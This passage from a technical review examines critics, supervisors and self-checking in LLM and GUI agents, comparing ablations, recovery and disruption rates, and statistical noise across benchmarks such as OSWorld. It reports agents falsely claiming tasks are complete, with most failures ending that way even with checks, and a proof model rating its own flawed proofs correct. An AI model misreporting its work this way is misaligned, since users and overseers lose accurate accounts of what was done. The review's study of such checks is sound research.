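No variant improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 25 points every time. The GAIA test used 30 tasks, enough to detect only effects of about 12 points or more, so MiniMax's loss is the only clear result there. The gains on ALFWorld are also weak evidence. Vasudev and colleagues report p = 0.014 for the 2.8-point gain, which, if uncorrected, narrowly misses their threshold of 0.0125 for testing four variants. They treat the gain as directional. The pilot correctly predicted a gain but not its size, as rollback gained 4.7 points on the 50 pilot tasks and 1.1 or 2.1 on the full set.

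The rates also transfer badly between benchmarks. Pooled over HotPotQA and GAIA, r was 25% for GLM, 17% for Qwen and 12% for MiniMax, and d was 15%, 22% and 35%. Combined with the agents' failure rates on HotPotQA, these figures predict losses of about 3, 5 and 18 points. The order is right, and the sizes are roughly right for GLM and Qwen. On GAIA they predict gains of about 11 points for GLM and 10 for Qwen, but both agents lost points. Vasudev and colleagues write that their framework predicts the direction of the effect in every experiment, but that holds only if one measures r and d separately for each benchmark.

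### Why the interruptions did harm

In the HotPotQA run with 54 correct answers, the harness intervened at least three times on 78 of the 100 questions. Without the critic, the agent failed only 42 questions, so the harness repeatedly interrupted at least 36 (62%) of the 58 questions that the agent answered correctly on its own. A critic that ranks examples well can still interrupt this many successful runs if its threshold is too low for the mix of successes and failures.

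Vasudev and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 for Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, with calibrated rollback, and success was always lower than the 57% reached with no critic. It ranged from 43% to 54%, with the best result at 0.7. The results were uneven, and success fell again at 0.9, where the critic intervenes least, which suggests that noise accounts for some of the differences.

A further experiment compared the trained critic with random interruptions. Random rollbacks on 20% of steps gave 48.3% success, while rollbacks on half of the steps gave 41.7%. Random interruptions at the critic's frequency gave 49.0%, compared with 51.0% for the critic at its usual threshold. With 100 questions, a two-point difference is too small to show that the critic's timing was better than chance. A rule that used no model and allowed rollbacks only after step 5 reached 53.0%.

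A larger critic or a different warning message did not reliably help either. A 14-billion-parameter critic reached an AUROC of at most 0.927 on the same training data. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation to replace the standard warning, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its baseline, and MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

All the losses that Vasudev and colleagues traced came from tasks that the agent alone would have completed at step 0 or 1. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners that also means "ghost man". The agent correctly answered "gweilo" at once, but after three interventions it failed because it returned Chinese characters instead of the English spelling the question called for. In another run, the agent knew immediately which star of *Roseanne* appeared in *Scream 2*, but the critic's first flag sent it to search, the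 search triggered another flag, and it ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax, the share of HotPotQA questions that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

Banning interventions before step 2 recovered two to three points on HotPotQA. But on ALFWorld, where early interventions had helped Qwen, allowing only late ones removed the benefit. Success was 5.8% with warnings and 4.3% with rollback, no better than the agent alone.

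### How much a perfect critic could add

To separate poor detection from poor repair, Vasudev and colleagues calculated what rollback would achieve on HotPotQA if it were applied only to the runs that were going to fail. They compared the result with best-of-two selection, in which the agent makes two complete attempts and a perfect judge picks the better one.

| Condition | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
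|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 57.0% | 70.3% | 64.0% |
| Perfect critic | 64.7% (+7.7) | 75.0% (+4.7) | 68.0% (+4.0) |
| Perfect best-of-two | 68.0% (+11.0) | 77.0% (+6.7) | 75.0% (+11.0) |

The running text of the paper puts the gain from selection at 11 to 17 points, which doesn't match these figures.

With perfect detection, s is 1, f is 0, and the change in success reduces to p·a. Dividing each gain by the failure rate p gives a, the share of flagged failures that the agent repaired. This was 18% for Qwen, 16% for GLM and 11% for MiniMax. Because detection is already perfect here, raising these figures would require a more useful intervention or an agent that makes better use of it.

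Selecting between two attempts has a higher maximum success rate because the critic doesn't interfere with either, but it requires a full second run, and a real judge makes mistakes. On the few tasks where one run had succeeded and another had failed, the trained critic picked the successful run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. Selection among real GUI attempts has other problems too, such as side effects from one attempt that affect the next.

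The formula carries over to GUI agents, but the measured rates may not, because none of the three benchmarks involves a graphical interface. A GUI agent can't finish a task at step 0, so it is less exposed to the main kind of harm seen on HotPotQA. But rollback works only if the harness can restore the earlier state, which is often impossible after an agent has sent a message or saved over a file. The agent received only a warning that failure was likely, whereas a GUI critic can report a specific problem, such as the wrong menu being open. The critic was also a separate, much smaller model, so the experiment does not test self-critique.

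### Interventions that did more good

Later experiments with other interventions found much larger gains. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) had supervisor models monitor agents doing simulated back-office work for an online shop. Before each irreversible step, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let the action pass or replace it, but it could intervene only once per run. The environment can restore any earlier state exactly, so Canale and Soulis compared each replacement with a placebo in which the harness replayed the agent's original action from the same point. This control removes differences caused by rerunning alone.

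Five supervisors raised success on 62 failing runs by 31 to 46 points. On 25 runs that were heading for success, they intervened between one and eight times, with an average effect between 0 and +0.8 points. So r was high and d was close to zero. This may be partly because the supervisor supplied the next action itself, so the agent did not have to work out what a warning meant.

However, Canale and Soulis chose runs for their stability. They kept failures that replay almost never fixed and successes that replay reproduced at least 80% of the time, so the sample has few borderline runs, which an interruption can spoil most easily. The sample of successes is also small. Even if none of 25 runs is spoiled, the true disruption rate could be as high as 11%, and an agent with 86% success and r = 0.45 needs a rate below about 7% for the critic to help.

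The result has some bearing on self-critique because one of the best supervisors, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was also the worker that had produced about two thirds of the failing runs. It reviewed the runs in a fresh context, with a separate call at each checkpoint, and gained 43.5 points across all of them.

*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) included the ordinary successes that Canale and Soulis had filtered out. The researchers took 1,864 runs by two open-weight agents on ALFWorld, AppWorld (coding against simulated apps) and WebShop (buying products in a simulated store). At every step except the last, they tried four kinds of help: a reflection by the agent's own model, feedback from a critic that could inspect a copy of the environment, an action from a stronger model, and advice based on past failures. They ran each of the roughly 82,000 continuations to its end.

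On AppWorld, all four kinds of help lowered the scores of successful runs when given at a random step, by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other on a scale from 0 to 1. The weaker agent lost 9.9 points when every run was steered once. The signals that best identified failing runs were poor at identifying the step at which help would work. In runs that could still be saved, the step judged to be the first error was usually in the last third, while help was most effective in the middle.

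Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on the measured outcomes and capped the share of successful runs it could disturb at between 5% and 30%. The agent with the monitor beat the unassisted agent in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. Most of that average came from ALFWorld, and the gains on AppWorld were only one to five points. When they raised the cap to 100%, the gain shrank in nine of the 12 settings. The cap works directly on f, but the monitor needs a large set of replayed runs for every new agent and benchmark.

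A failure score may also be the wrong thing to act on. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs from the same point with three choices: continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. No threshold on the score could separate the two groups, and calibration doesn't help because it rescales the scores without changing their order.

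Zhang and colleagues trained a controller on the outcome of each choice. On 300 new tasks, it handed 35% of runs to a stronger model, GPT-5.4, and 45% succeeded. A controller that reacted to predicted failure handed over 48%, and 37% succeeded. In a pilot with eight starting points, having the same model repair its own run beat continuing in at most one case.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

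The low repair rates have a precedent in earlier work on question answering, where the model can check its answer only against its own reasoning. Several papers had reported that language models improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains depended on the experimenters using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. The model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one, which sets d to zero in the formula.

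With the correct answers available in this way, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Without them, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones on both tests, and its scores fell to 75.1% on GSM8K and 38.1% on CommonSenseQA after one round of review. GPT-4 also fell, from 95.5% to 91.5% on GSM8K.

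Huang and colleagues also argued that methods should be compared using the same number of model responses. On GSM8K, a debate among copies of a model scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. The same objection applies to any GUI critic whose calls could have been used for another attempt.

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) covers the work that followed and concludes that no earlier study showed successful self-correction in general tasks with feedback from a prompted model alone, but that self-correction works where reliable outside feedback exists or after large-scale fine-tuning. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separates the ability to keep right answers from the ability to fix wrong ones, which correspond closely to a low d and a high r. Prompts that improved one tended to weaken the other.

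Newer models review their work as they reason, but this seldom changes the result. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after their first candidate answer on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of the later reflections confirmed that answer. The reflections used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

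Self-critique depends heavily on how easy the answer is to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer and then revise without outside feedback. One task was SAT, in which the model looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked mechanically. Their counts imply that the models repaired between half and all of their wrong answers here and spoiled at most 6% of the right ones.

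On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5% after revision. The model repaired 12% of its wrong answers and spoiled 77% of its right ones. These rates and the initial failure rate of 89% are close to those of the ALFWorld pilot, and the small gain has the same cause. The model can sometimes reach the right answer just by switching options, so a recovery rate of 12% doesn't show that it recognised its mistakes.

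Training can improve self-checking further. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that their proof-writing model tended to rate its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They trained it to write an assessment after each proof and rewarded it for agreeing with the verifier, including when that meant reporting an error. The trained model improved its proofs over as many as eight rounds and could use its own scores to pick out its better attempts. On the hardest problems, they ran 64 separate checks on each candidate proof and stopped early only when a proof passed all of them.

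## Taking the critic out of a complete system

The recovery and disruption rates measured so far come from agents that answer questions, do simulated chores or process shop orders. For GUI agents, the usual evidence about a critic is an ablation, in which developers run the complete agent on a benchmark and then run it on the same tasks without the critic. Most publish only the two success rates. The difference between them gives the share of tasks the critic rescued minus the share it spoiled, but not either share separately. That difference is often only a few percentage points, and two runs of an unchanged agent can differ by that much.

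### How much two identical runs differ

Suppose an agent completes 70% of OSWorld's 361 tasks. If each task were an independent trial, the standard error of that score would be

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 361) = 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, 3.4 points. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which here takes about 6.7 points.

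This calculation overstates the noise in an ablation, because both runs use the same tasks. Only tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails add variation. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured how common such tasks are by running agents repeatedly on OSWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of its attempts but completed only 61.2% of the tasks in all three runs. Agent S3 with GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, and about 36% in all ten.

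The two figures for Sonnet also put bounds on how many tasks can change outcome between two identical runs, though the paper does not make this calculation. Let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of tasks that succeeded once and twice in three runs. The average success rate gives (f₁ + 2f₂ + 3 × 0.612)/3 = 0.702, so f₁ + 2f₂ = 0.27, and f₁ + f₂ lies between 0.135 and 0.27. On each of these tasks, two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree, so two runs disagree on 9% to 18% of all tasks, or 32 to 65 of the 361. If the changes go either way with equal probability, the net difference has a standard deviation of six to eight tasks, or 1.6 to 2.2 points. This is well below 3.4 points and consistent with the 1.5-point standard deviation of Agent S3's single runs on the leaderboard.

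McNemar's test works directly on the tasks that changed. If b tasks improve and c tasks get worse, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if χ² exceeds 3.84. In an ablation of a critic, b is the number of tasks it rescued and c the number it spoiled. A critic that rescues 18 tasks and spoils eight just passes (100/26 = 3.85). A critic that rescues 25 and spoils 15 has the same net gain of ten tasks and fails (100/40 = 2.5). The two overall scores can't separate these cases.

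Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count a task as solved in this test only if the agent solves it in all three runs, so b and c count gains and losses in reliable success. They also use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares how many times each task succeeded under the two settings. It ranks the changes by size and adds up the ranks of the improvements, so a task that goes from one success in three runs to two also counts.

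They also found that the share of tasks Sonnet solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a net loss of 20 tasks, when two of the runs used desktops with only cosmetic differences. Removing the randomness from the model's word choice raised the number of reliably solved tasks for two open models and lowered it for a third. All three still had a large gap between the number of tasks solved at least once and the number solved in all three runs. Fixing the model's settings therefore doesn't remove this noise from an ablation that is run only once.

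### AutoPC and WorldGUI-Agent

*AssistGUI* (Gao, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested AutoPC, an early GUI agent with a separate critic, on 100 Windows tasks in nine programs, including After Effects, PowerPoint and Word. Each task came with a short instructional video. A planner turned the video's subtitles into milestones and subtasks, and a parser converted each screenshot into structured text. GPT-4 served as planner, actor and critic.

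After each action, the critic received the subtask, the action and a computed list of differences between the parsed screens before and after the action. It answered yes or no to whether the action had worked and whether the subtask was finished, and explained any mistake. The actor moved on only when the critic marked the subtask as finished, so a wrong answer could make the actor skip a subtask or repeat one.

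The complete agent solved 46 tasks, compared with 41 without the critic, 35 without the planner and 37 without the instructional videos. Of the five-task difference the critic made, two tasks were in design programs and three in office programs, with no change in settings, file management or small utilities. This is weak evidence, because the critic could easily have turned six failures into successes and one success into a failure, which gives a χ² of 3.6. Gao and colleagues had expected a larger gain and attributed the shortfall to the critic's sometimes inaccurate judgements on complex tasks. The agent solved only four tasks when they removed text recognition from the parser, so perception mattered far more at the time.

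*WorldGUI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) placed critics at three points in the loop. Its benchmark has 111 basic tasks in ten desktop and web applications, plus 500 variants that start from an unusual state. For example, a menu the agent needs may already be open, and an agent that follows its plan without checking the screen will click the menu and close it.

In WorldGUI-Agent, a plan critic labels the draft plan as correct or as having wrong, missing or redundant steps, then writes a corrected plan. Before each subtask, a second critic compares the subtask with the screen and decides whether to carry it out, change it, skip it or treat it as already done. If the screenshot is unclear, the harness crops the relevant region and repeats the check. After each action, a third critic compares the screenshots before and after. If the action failed, this critic locates the right element again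 and writes a new action, up to three times.

| Version, all with GPT-4o | Success on 611 tasks |
|---|---|
| Complete agent | 26.0% |
| Without the plan critic | 18.5% |
| Without the check before each subtask | 19.8% |
| Without the critic after each action | 9.7% |
| Planning and acting only | 8.5% |

Removing the critic that runs after each action lowered the score by 16.3 points, by far the largest loss from removing a critic in any of these ablations. But this also took away up to three chances per action to find the right element and try again, so the figure measures the critic and the retries together. The other two checks added almost nothing on their own, as the agent with only those two scored 9.7%, against 8.5% for the agent with no checks. The losses from removing each of the three checks separately add up to 30 points, but the complete agent beat the one with no checks by only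 17.5, so an ablation can't divide a gain into shares for each component.

GPT-4o failed more than 90% of the tasks on its own, so a critic could turn few successes into failures. The complete agent reached 45.8% with GPT-5.1, but the ablation doesn't show how much of that depends on the critics.

The test also has weaknesses. Four participants judged the results, and most of the benchmark had no automatic scoring script. The 611 tasks are about six versions each of 111 tasks, and versions of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the effective sample is smaller than 611. The row for the agent without the plan critic also matches the row for the complete agent with a different model, Gemini 2.0, in nine of ten task categories. This is unlikely to be a coincidence and may be a copying error, so the plan critic's 7.5-point effect is the least reliable of the three results.

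### VLAA-GUI: criteria, a judge and a loop detector

Agents have since become much stronger, and they now fail more often by stopping too early than by missing a button. *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAA-GUI, an agent in which a single manager model plans and acts. The manager can call on separate models to locate elements on the screen, write code and search the web. Two critics, one for completion and one for loops, run whether or not the manager asks for help. The same backbone model serves as the manager and both critics, so this is self-critique.

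The completion check has two stages. The first takes place in the manager's own context. At the start of the task, the manager writes one to three success criteria as statements about what the screen should show, such as a file name in a folder or the position of a switch. The criteria describe the result and leave the route open. If a criterion depends on an exact value, such as a colour code, the manager marks it and must later cite the value as it appears on the screen or in a program's output. It updates the status of every criterion at each step:

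Gate(bₜ) = DONE if all K criteria hold and the screen is stable, otherwise CONTINUE

Here bₜ is the information available to the manager at step t (the instruction, the history and the current screen), and K is the number of criteria.

The manager may have left a requirement out of its list, so the second stage doesn't rely on the list alone. When the gate gives DONE, a separate call to the same model receives the original instruction, the current screenshot and the recent history. The prompt tells this judge to prefer a wrong rejection to a wrong approval. It must see confirmation that the agent saved a file or sent an email, and it may not accept a colour just because it looks about right. It returns a verdict, a reason and a list of missing steps. If it approves the result but also lists missing steps, or uses a phrase such as "not sure", the harness changes the approval to a rejection.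 The run ends as a success only if the gate and the judge agree that the task is done. Otherwise the judge's reasons go into the history and the manager continues.

The loop detector has three tiers:

- If the same action on the same target produces no visible change twice, the manager must switch to another way of interacting, for example from a mouse click to a keyboard shortcut.
- If the same screen appears three times without progress, the manager must change its whole approach, for example from menus to editing the file with a script.
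- After every action, a separate call to the model reads the recent trajectory and returns KEEP or SWITCH. It may not suggest a particular action. After a SWITCH, the harness bans the repeated action at the next step.

One recorded OSWorld run shows how the completion check works. The user writes that the slide number in a presentation is barely visible and asks for it to be red. The manager changes the colour on one master slide, a template that controls the look of other slides, and claims to be done. The judge rejects the claim because the number is still grey and the file is unsaved. The manager then calls the search agent, which returns a tutorial that advises repeating the change on every master slide. The manager finds a second master that it had missed, changes both and claims completion again. The colour is now right, but the judge rejects this claim because the file is still unsaved.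 It accepts the third claim, after the manager saves the file with Ctrl+S.

The judge was right both times, but its first rejection did not mention the second master slide. That information came from the tutorial, and without the search agent the manager might have failed despite the judge's correct verdict.

### What VLAA-GUI's completion check adds

Han and colleagues ran the ablation on OSWorld with two backbones and three step budgets. They report the number of false completions and the percentage of completion claims that were correct. The last column shows the approximate number of correct claims, calculated from these two figures.

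| Backbone and step budget | Success without → with the check | False completions without → with | Correct completions without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15 steps | 61.6% → 64.1% | 73 → 63 | 216 → 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 steps | 68.5% → 71.1% | 98 → 86 | 239 → 250 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 steps | 68.8% → 71.7% | 105 → 91 | 240 → 252 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 steps | 54.5% → 43.2% | 63 → 28 | 194 → 150 |
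| Gemini 3 Flash, 50 steps | 66.0% → 63.1% | 97 → 72 | 233 → 211 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 100 steps | 67.3% → 68.8% | 102 → 100 | 236 → 237 |

With Sonnet at 100 steps, the check reduced false completions by 14 and added about 12 correct ones, for a gain of 2.86 points. Most of the runs it kept from ending early seem to have succeeded.

Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, did worse with the check. At 50 steps it scored 66.00% without the check and 63.14% with it. There were 25 fewer false completions, but also about 22 fewer correct ones. At 15 steps the check removed more correct completions than false ones, and the success rate fell by 11 points. Han and colleagues attribute this to the step budget. They explain that Gemini 3 Flash needs more actions than Sonnet to finish a task, and the extra checking and tool calls use up steps it needs for the task. If only false completions were measured, the check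 would look most successful at 15 steps, where it lowered the success rate the most.

The gain with Sonnet equals about ten tasks. If VLAA-GUI's results vary as much as Sonnet's did in the repeated runs, 32 to 65 tasks would change outcome by chance, and χ² would be between 1.5 and 3.1, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With three runs per setting, the same gain would be two to three standard deviations from zero, enough to distinguish it from chance.

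The similar gains at all three budgets may not be independent results. In four of the five task categories, the complete agent's scores with Sonnet at 50 and 100 steps differ by at most 0.01 points, which suggests that the scores come from one set of runs cut off at different lengths.

The evidence is stronger on WindowsAgentArena. Gemini 3 Flash, the model that did worse with the check on OSWorld at 50 steps, scored 60.4% with the check and 51.3% without it at the same step limit, a loss of 14 of the 154 tasks. At 100 steps, it scored 61.0% with the check and 51.3% without it. The loss at 50 steps would be statistically significant unless more than 51 tasks, a third of the benchmark, changed outcome. Nine of the 14 tasks were in LibreOffice, where the agent solved 14 of 43 with the check and five without it. These tasks usually end with a saved document, so a judge that requires evidence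 of the save may be especially useful there, although the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. On media tasks, the agent solved two more without the check.

With the same model and 50 steps, the same check lowered the score by 2.9 points on one benchmark and raised it by 9.1 on another. Removing the web search had a larger effect on WindowsAgentArena, lowering the score by 11.0 points at 50 steps.

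The loop detector added less, only 0.04 points with Sonnet at 100 steps. With Gemini 3 Flash, it added 4.2 points at 50 steps and 1.8 at 100, but lowered the score by 6.2 at 15, where a forced change of strategy uses steps the agent can't spare. Most failed runs contained no loop even without the detector, and adding it reduced the share with a loop from 12.1% to 9.1% for Sonnet and from 20.7% to 16.2% for Gemini.

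### The false completions that remain

Even with the check, most failures end with a false claim of success. At 100 steps, false completions ended 91 of Sonnet's 99 failed tasks (92%) and 100 of Gemini's 116 (86%). Because the gate and the judge must agree that a task is complete, both had accepted the wrong result each time. Han and colleagues acknowledge that one cause is a mismatch between the screen and the file on disk.

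In other cases, the instruction may not contain enough information to detect the error. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld's instructions to state what the scoring script checks, without giving away the steps. For example, one original instruction asks for an entry on the researcher Yann LeCun in an existing table, and the rewritten one names the file, the six columns and which version of each citation figure to use.

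With the rewritten instructions, Sonnet's average success rose from 70.2% to 73.1%, and GPT-5's from 57.6% to 68.1%. The gain for Sonnet is about as large as the gain from VLAA-GUI's completion check. A critic that receives only the user's words and the screen can't check a requirement that appears only in the script, so it will approve some results that fail the benchmark.

### Moving the parts into another agent

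Han and colleagues tested whether the components work outside their own system by adding them to CoAct-1, an agent in which an orchestrator assigns each subtask either to a model that operates the screen or to one that writes code. They used 60 OSWorld tasks, chosen to roughly preserve the benchmark's mix of applications, with Gemini 3 Flash as the manager and a limit of 100 steps.

| Added to the agent | CoAct-1 | VLAA-GUI's bare framework |
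|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| Completion check | 68.9% | 67.2% |
| Loop detector | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| Search agent | 66.0% | 68.9% |
| All three | 70.3% | 77.2% |

The right-hand column shows scores on the same 60 tasks with the components added to VLAA-GUI's own manager, coding agent and element locator. The completion check is the most useful single addition in CoAct-1 but the least useful in VLAA-GUI. One task is worth 1.7 points, so the check's gain in CoAct-1 is a little over two tasks and the gain from all three parts is about three. The standard error of one score is more than six points. Han and colleagues present these as point estimates and do not claim significance. The test does show that the components can run inside another agent without obvious harm.

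On the full 361 tasks, the combined gain is also much smaller than 12 points. With Sonnet, the bare framework scored 69.19% and the complete one 71.67%, a gain of 2.48 points from all three additions. Removing the completion check alone lowered the score by more, 2.86 points. Noise is a simpler explanation for this than the loop detector and the search agent doing slight harm without the check.

In the 60-task runs, adding the check alone to the bare framework also raised the average number of actions per task from 16.8 to 27.3, the number of model calls from 28 to at least 89, and the recorded cost per task from at least $0.14 to at least $0.72. The complete agent made only 47 calls because its other components shortened the runs.

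### openJiuwen: checks without another model call

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Huawei tried to get the benefit of checking without a second model. Their agent, openJiuwen, described in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, is built around Claude Opus 5, and many of its checks are ordinary program code that reads the state of the machine. It scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified in November 2026, about ten points more than Anthropic's own agent with the same model and three more than the best entry on the leaderboard.

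Before the main run, a separate read-only agent inspects the installed programs and the files the task names, and loads notes on how the relevant applications work. It may declare the task impossible and end it, but only if it reports evidence and a reason. This pass uses up to 20 model calls, and the main loop makes no additional calls for checking.

During the run, the harness counts things the screen doesn't show, such as the actions left, the edits made to each window since the last save, and identical failed commands. It reminds the model to save after six edits. When a command has failed in the same way three times, the harness advises the model to change its approach, and after six failures it refuses the command.

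The harness sends each click or keystroke only if it can bring the target window to the front, and otherwise reports a failure. After sending the input, it returns a success mark and a new screenshot of the window. The mark means only that the harness delivered the input, so the model still has to judge from the screenshot whether it had the right effect. The model can also read a saved file back from disk. In the terms used for other agents, the actor performs a same-context critique with better evidence.

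| Removed | Tasks tested | Score with → without |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection before the first action | 50, operating system and image editing | 50 → 47 |
| Counters and reminders, latest screenshot only | 93, several applications | 83.2 → 77.1 |
| Counters and reminders, all screenshots kept | 93, several applications | 83.2 → 78.1 |
| Result after each action | 49, word processing and image editing | 49 → 47 |

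The last row comes closest to an ablation of a critic. Yu and colleagues traced both lost tasks, and neither loss came from a missing check. In one, the user asked the agent to change uppercase text to lowercase. The agent converted only the passages written entirely in capitals, but the reference answer had every letter in lowercase. In the other, the agent flipped an image, saved it and checked the file, but the benchmark's export step then produced no output. This task had also failed in an earlier run of the complete agent.

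The checks did reduce cost. On the 26 image-editing tasks, the agent without them asked to see the screen 195 times, compared with 61 for the complete agent. Removing the checks raised model calls from 331 to 513 and the estimated cost from $31 to $48, and hardly changed the time per task. Opus 5 verified its work either way, but without the harness's automatic screenshot it used a separate call each time. The word-processing figures follow the same pattern, although the complete run there used an older version of the harness.

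Yu and colleagues designed the inspection before the first action partly to stop the agent from forcing a result when a task is impossible, but the agent without it still recognised all 14 impossible tasks in the sample. The three tasks it lost were all possible. It wrongly gave up on one, and on the other two it missed conventions in the background notes that the harness supplies in advance, such as that "the current directory" means the directory of the open terminal.

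Removing the counters and reminders had the largest effect, a loss of five or six points. But both versions without them also kept a different number of screenshots than the complete agent, which keeps three, so the loss could come from the missing reminders, the screenshots or both.

The complete agent had a perfect score on the tasks used in the first and last rows, so no change could have raised it. Some of those perfect scores were probably luck, and the unchanged agent might also have failed a task or two on a second run. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that differences of one or two tasks are within normal variation.

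### What else changes when the critic goes

An ablation compares a tuned system with an untuned version of it. The developers wrote the prompts, chose the thresholds and fixed mistakes with the critic in place. The prompt for openJiuwen contains about two dozen general working rules, and its developers wrote most of the agent's rules after observing a failure. The same prompt may no longer suit the agent once a component is removed. Developers who had worked without a critic from the start might have found another way to get the same result, so an ablation can overstate how much the critic matters.

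Each of the four teams tested its own system under conditions it chose. Huawei's team ran each ablation on the applications where it expected the component to matter, which makes an effect easier to find but doesn't give its size on the whole benchmark. The losses in its three ablations add up to about 11 tasks, even with the larger figure for the counters, while its lead over Anthropic's agent is about 37 tasks. The rest of the lead may come from parts that stayed in place throughout, such as the file inspector, the working rules and the freedom to run code without using up the action budget, or from applications the ablations didn't cover.

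Sonnet 4.6 scores 72.1% on OSWorld-Verified with Anthropic's own computer-use tools, slightly more than the 71.7% it reaches inside the complete VLAA-GUI. Han and colleagues treat this score as a reference, not a control, because Anthropic's agent uses different tools to find elements on the screen. Still, the completion check may mostly make up for weaknesses in the rest of VLAA-GUI, and Sonnet might gain less from the check in a harness that suits it better.

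## Separate agents or one model that checks itself

An ablation removes a component from a system whose prompts and thresholds were designed for the full set. Some researchers instead keep the model fixed and compare different ways of dividing the roles on the same tasks. If a strong model already plans and checks its work in its own context, extra agents add little besides more calls and handovers. Other researchers train the model to check its own work, so it needs no separate critic at run time.

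### Removing the planner

Agent S2 succeeded Agent S and kept its hierarchy, in which a manager writes a list of subtasks and a worker carries them out. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) removed the manager and let the worker plan for itself. They ran both versions on OSWorld with GPT-5 and a limit of 100 steps.

| Version, all with GPT-5 | Success | Model calls per task | Time per task |
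|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 | 48.8% | 73.6 | 39 minutes |
| Agent S2 without the manager | 57.9% | 41.4 | 19 minutes |
| Agent S3 (no manager, with a coding agent) | 62.6% | 35.1 | 15 minutes |

Without the manager, the agent completed about 33 more of the 361 tasks and made 44% fewer model calls. If single runs vary as much as Agent S3's do on the leaderboard, the gain in completed tasks is more than four standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

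Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that a separate planner is unnecessary because current models can keep a short plan in context, and that it can do harm when its subgoals become stale. For example, if the manager's first subtask is to log in to a website but the browser is already logged in, a worker that has to finish the subtask will look for a login page that never appears, while a worker without a fixed list can replan from the current screen at any step. The totals are consistent with this explanation but don't isolate it, because removing the manager also removes every handover between manager and worker.

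By contrast, older results favored a separate planner. AutoPC, which used GPT-4, did worse without its planner, and CODA's gains came from training the planner. Agent S2 came out in April 2025, four months before GPT-5, so its developers designed the hierarchy for weaker models. A planner seems to help only when the actor can't plan, and to hinder it otherwise.

The same could be true of a separate critic, which also works from a partial copy of the actor's context. Agent S3 keeps some checking. Its coding agent ends each session with a list of things to inspect, and the worker has instructions to confirm the changes on the screen before finishing. In one recorded run, the coding agent hid the spreadsheet rows containing "N/A", but the worker wrongly concluded that this had failed and tried to redo the job by hand. Agent S3's larger gains came from a judge that chooses among whole attempts.

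### Adding a planner and a verifier

Lu and colleagues instead added roles to a single agent. Their agent CUAWright, published in October 2026, works alone by default. For the comparison they gave it a planner, which writes a plan and the criteria for success, and a verifier, which judges from the record of the run whether the agent has met those criteria. They tested both versions on 105 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0, with a limit of 300 steps for all roles together.

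| Model | Version | Partial | Strict | Cost per task | Median turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | one agent | 63.2% | 25.7% | $10.1 | 73 |
| GPT-5.5 | with planner and verifier | 60.4% | 23.8% | $9.6 | 137 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | one agent | 67.9% | 27.6% | $4.4 | 101 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | with planner and verifier | 67.3% | 24.7% | $5.3 | 151 |

The single agent scored slightly higher on every measure, but on the strict measure it led by only two tasks with GPT-5.5 and three with GPT-5.6 Sol, which could be chance. The experiment makes a large benefit from the extra roles unlikely, even though they raised the median number of turns by 88% and 50%, respectively. Cost changed less than the number of turns, and with GPT-5.5 it fell slightly, perhaps because each helper works in its own short context.

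Lu and colleagues read the traces by hand and offer two reasons. First, the planner often failed to write accurate success criteria, so the verifier checked against the wrong ones. Second, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol already verified their own answers without a separate agent. Huawei's ablation of openJiuwen supports the second reason, because Claude Opus 5 checked its work whether or not the harness supplied a screenshot after each action.

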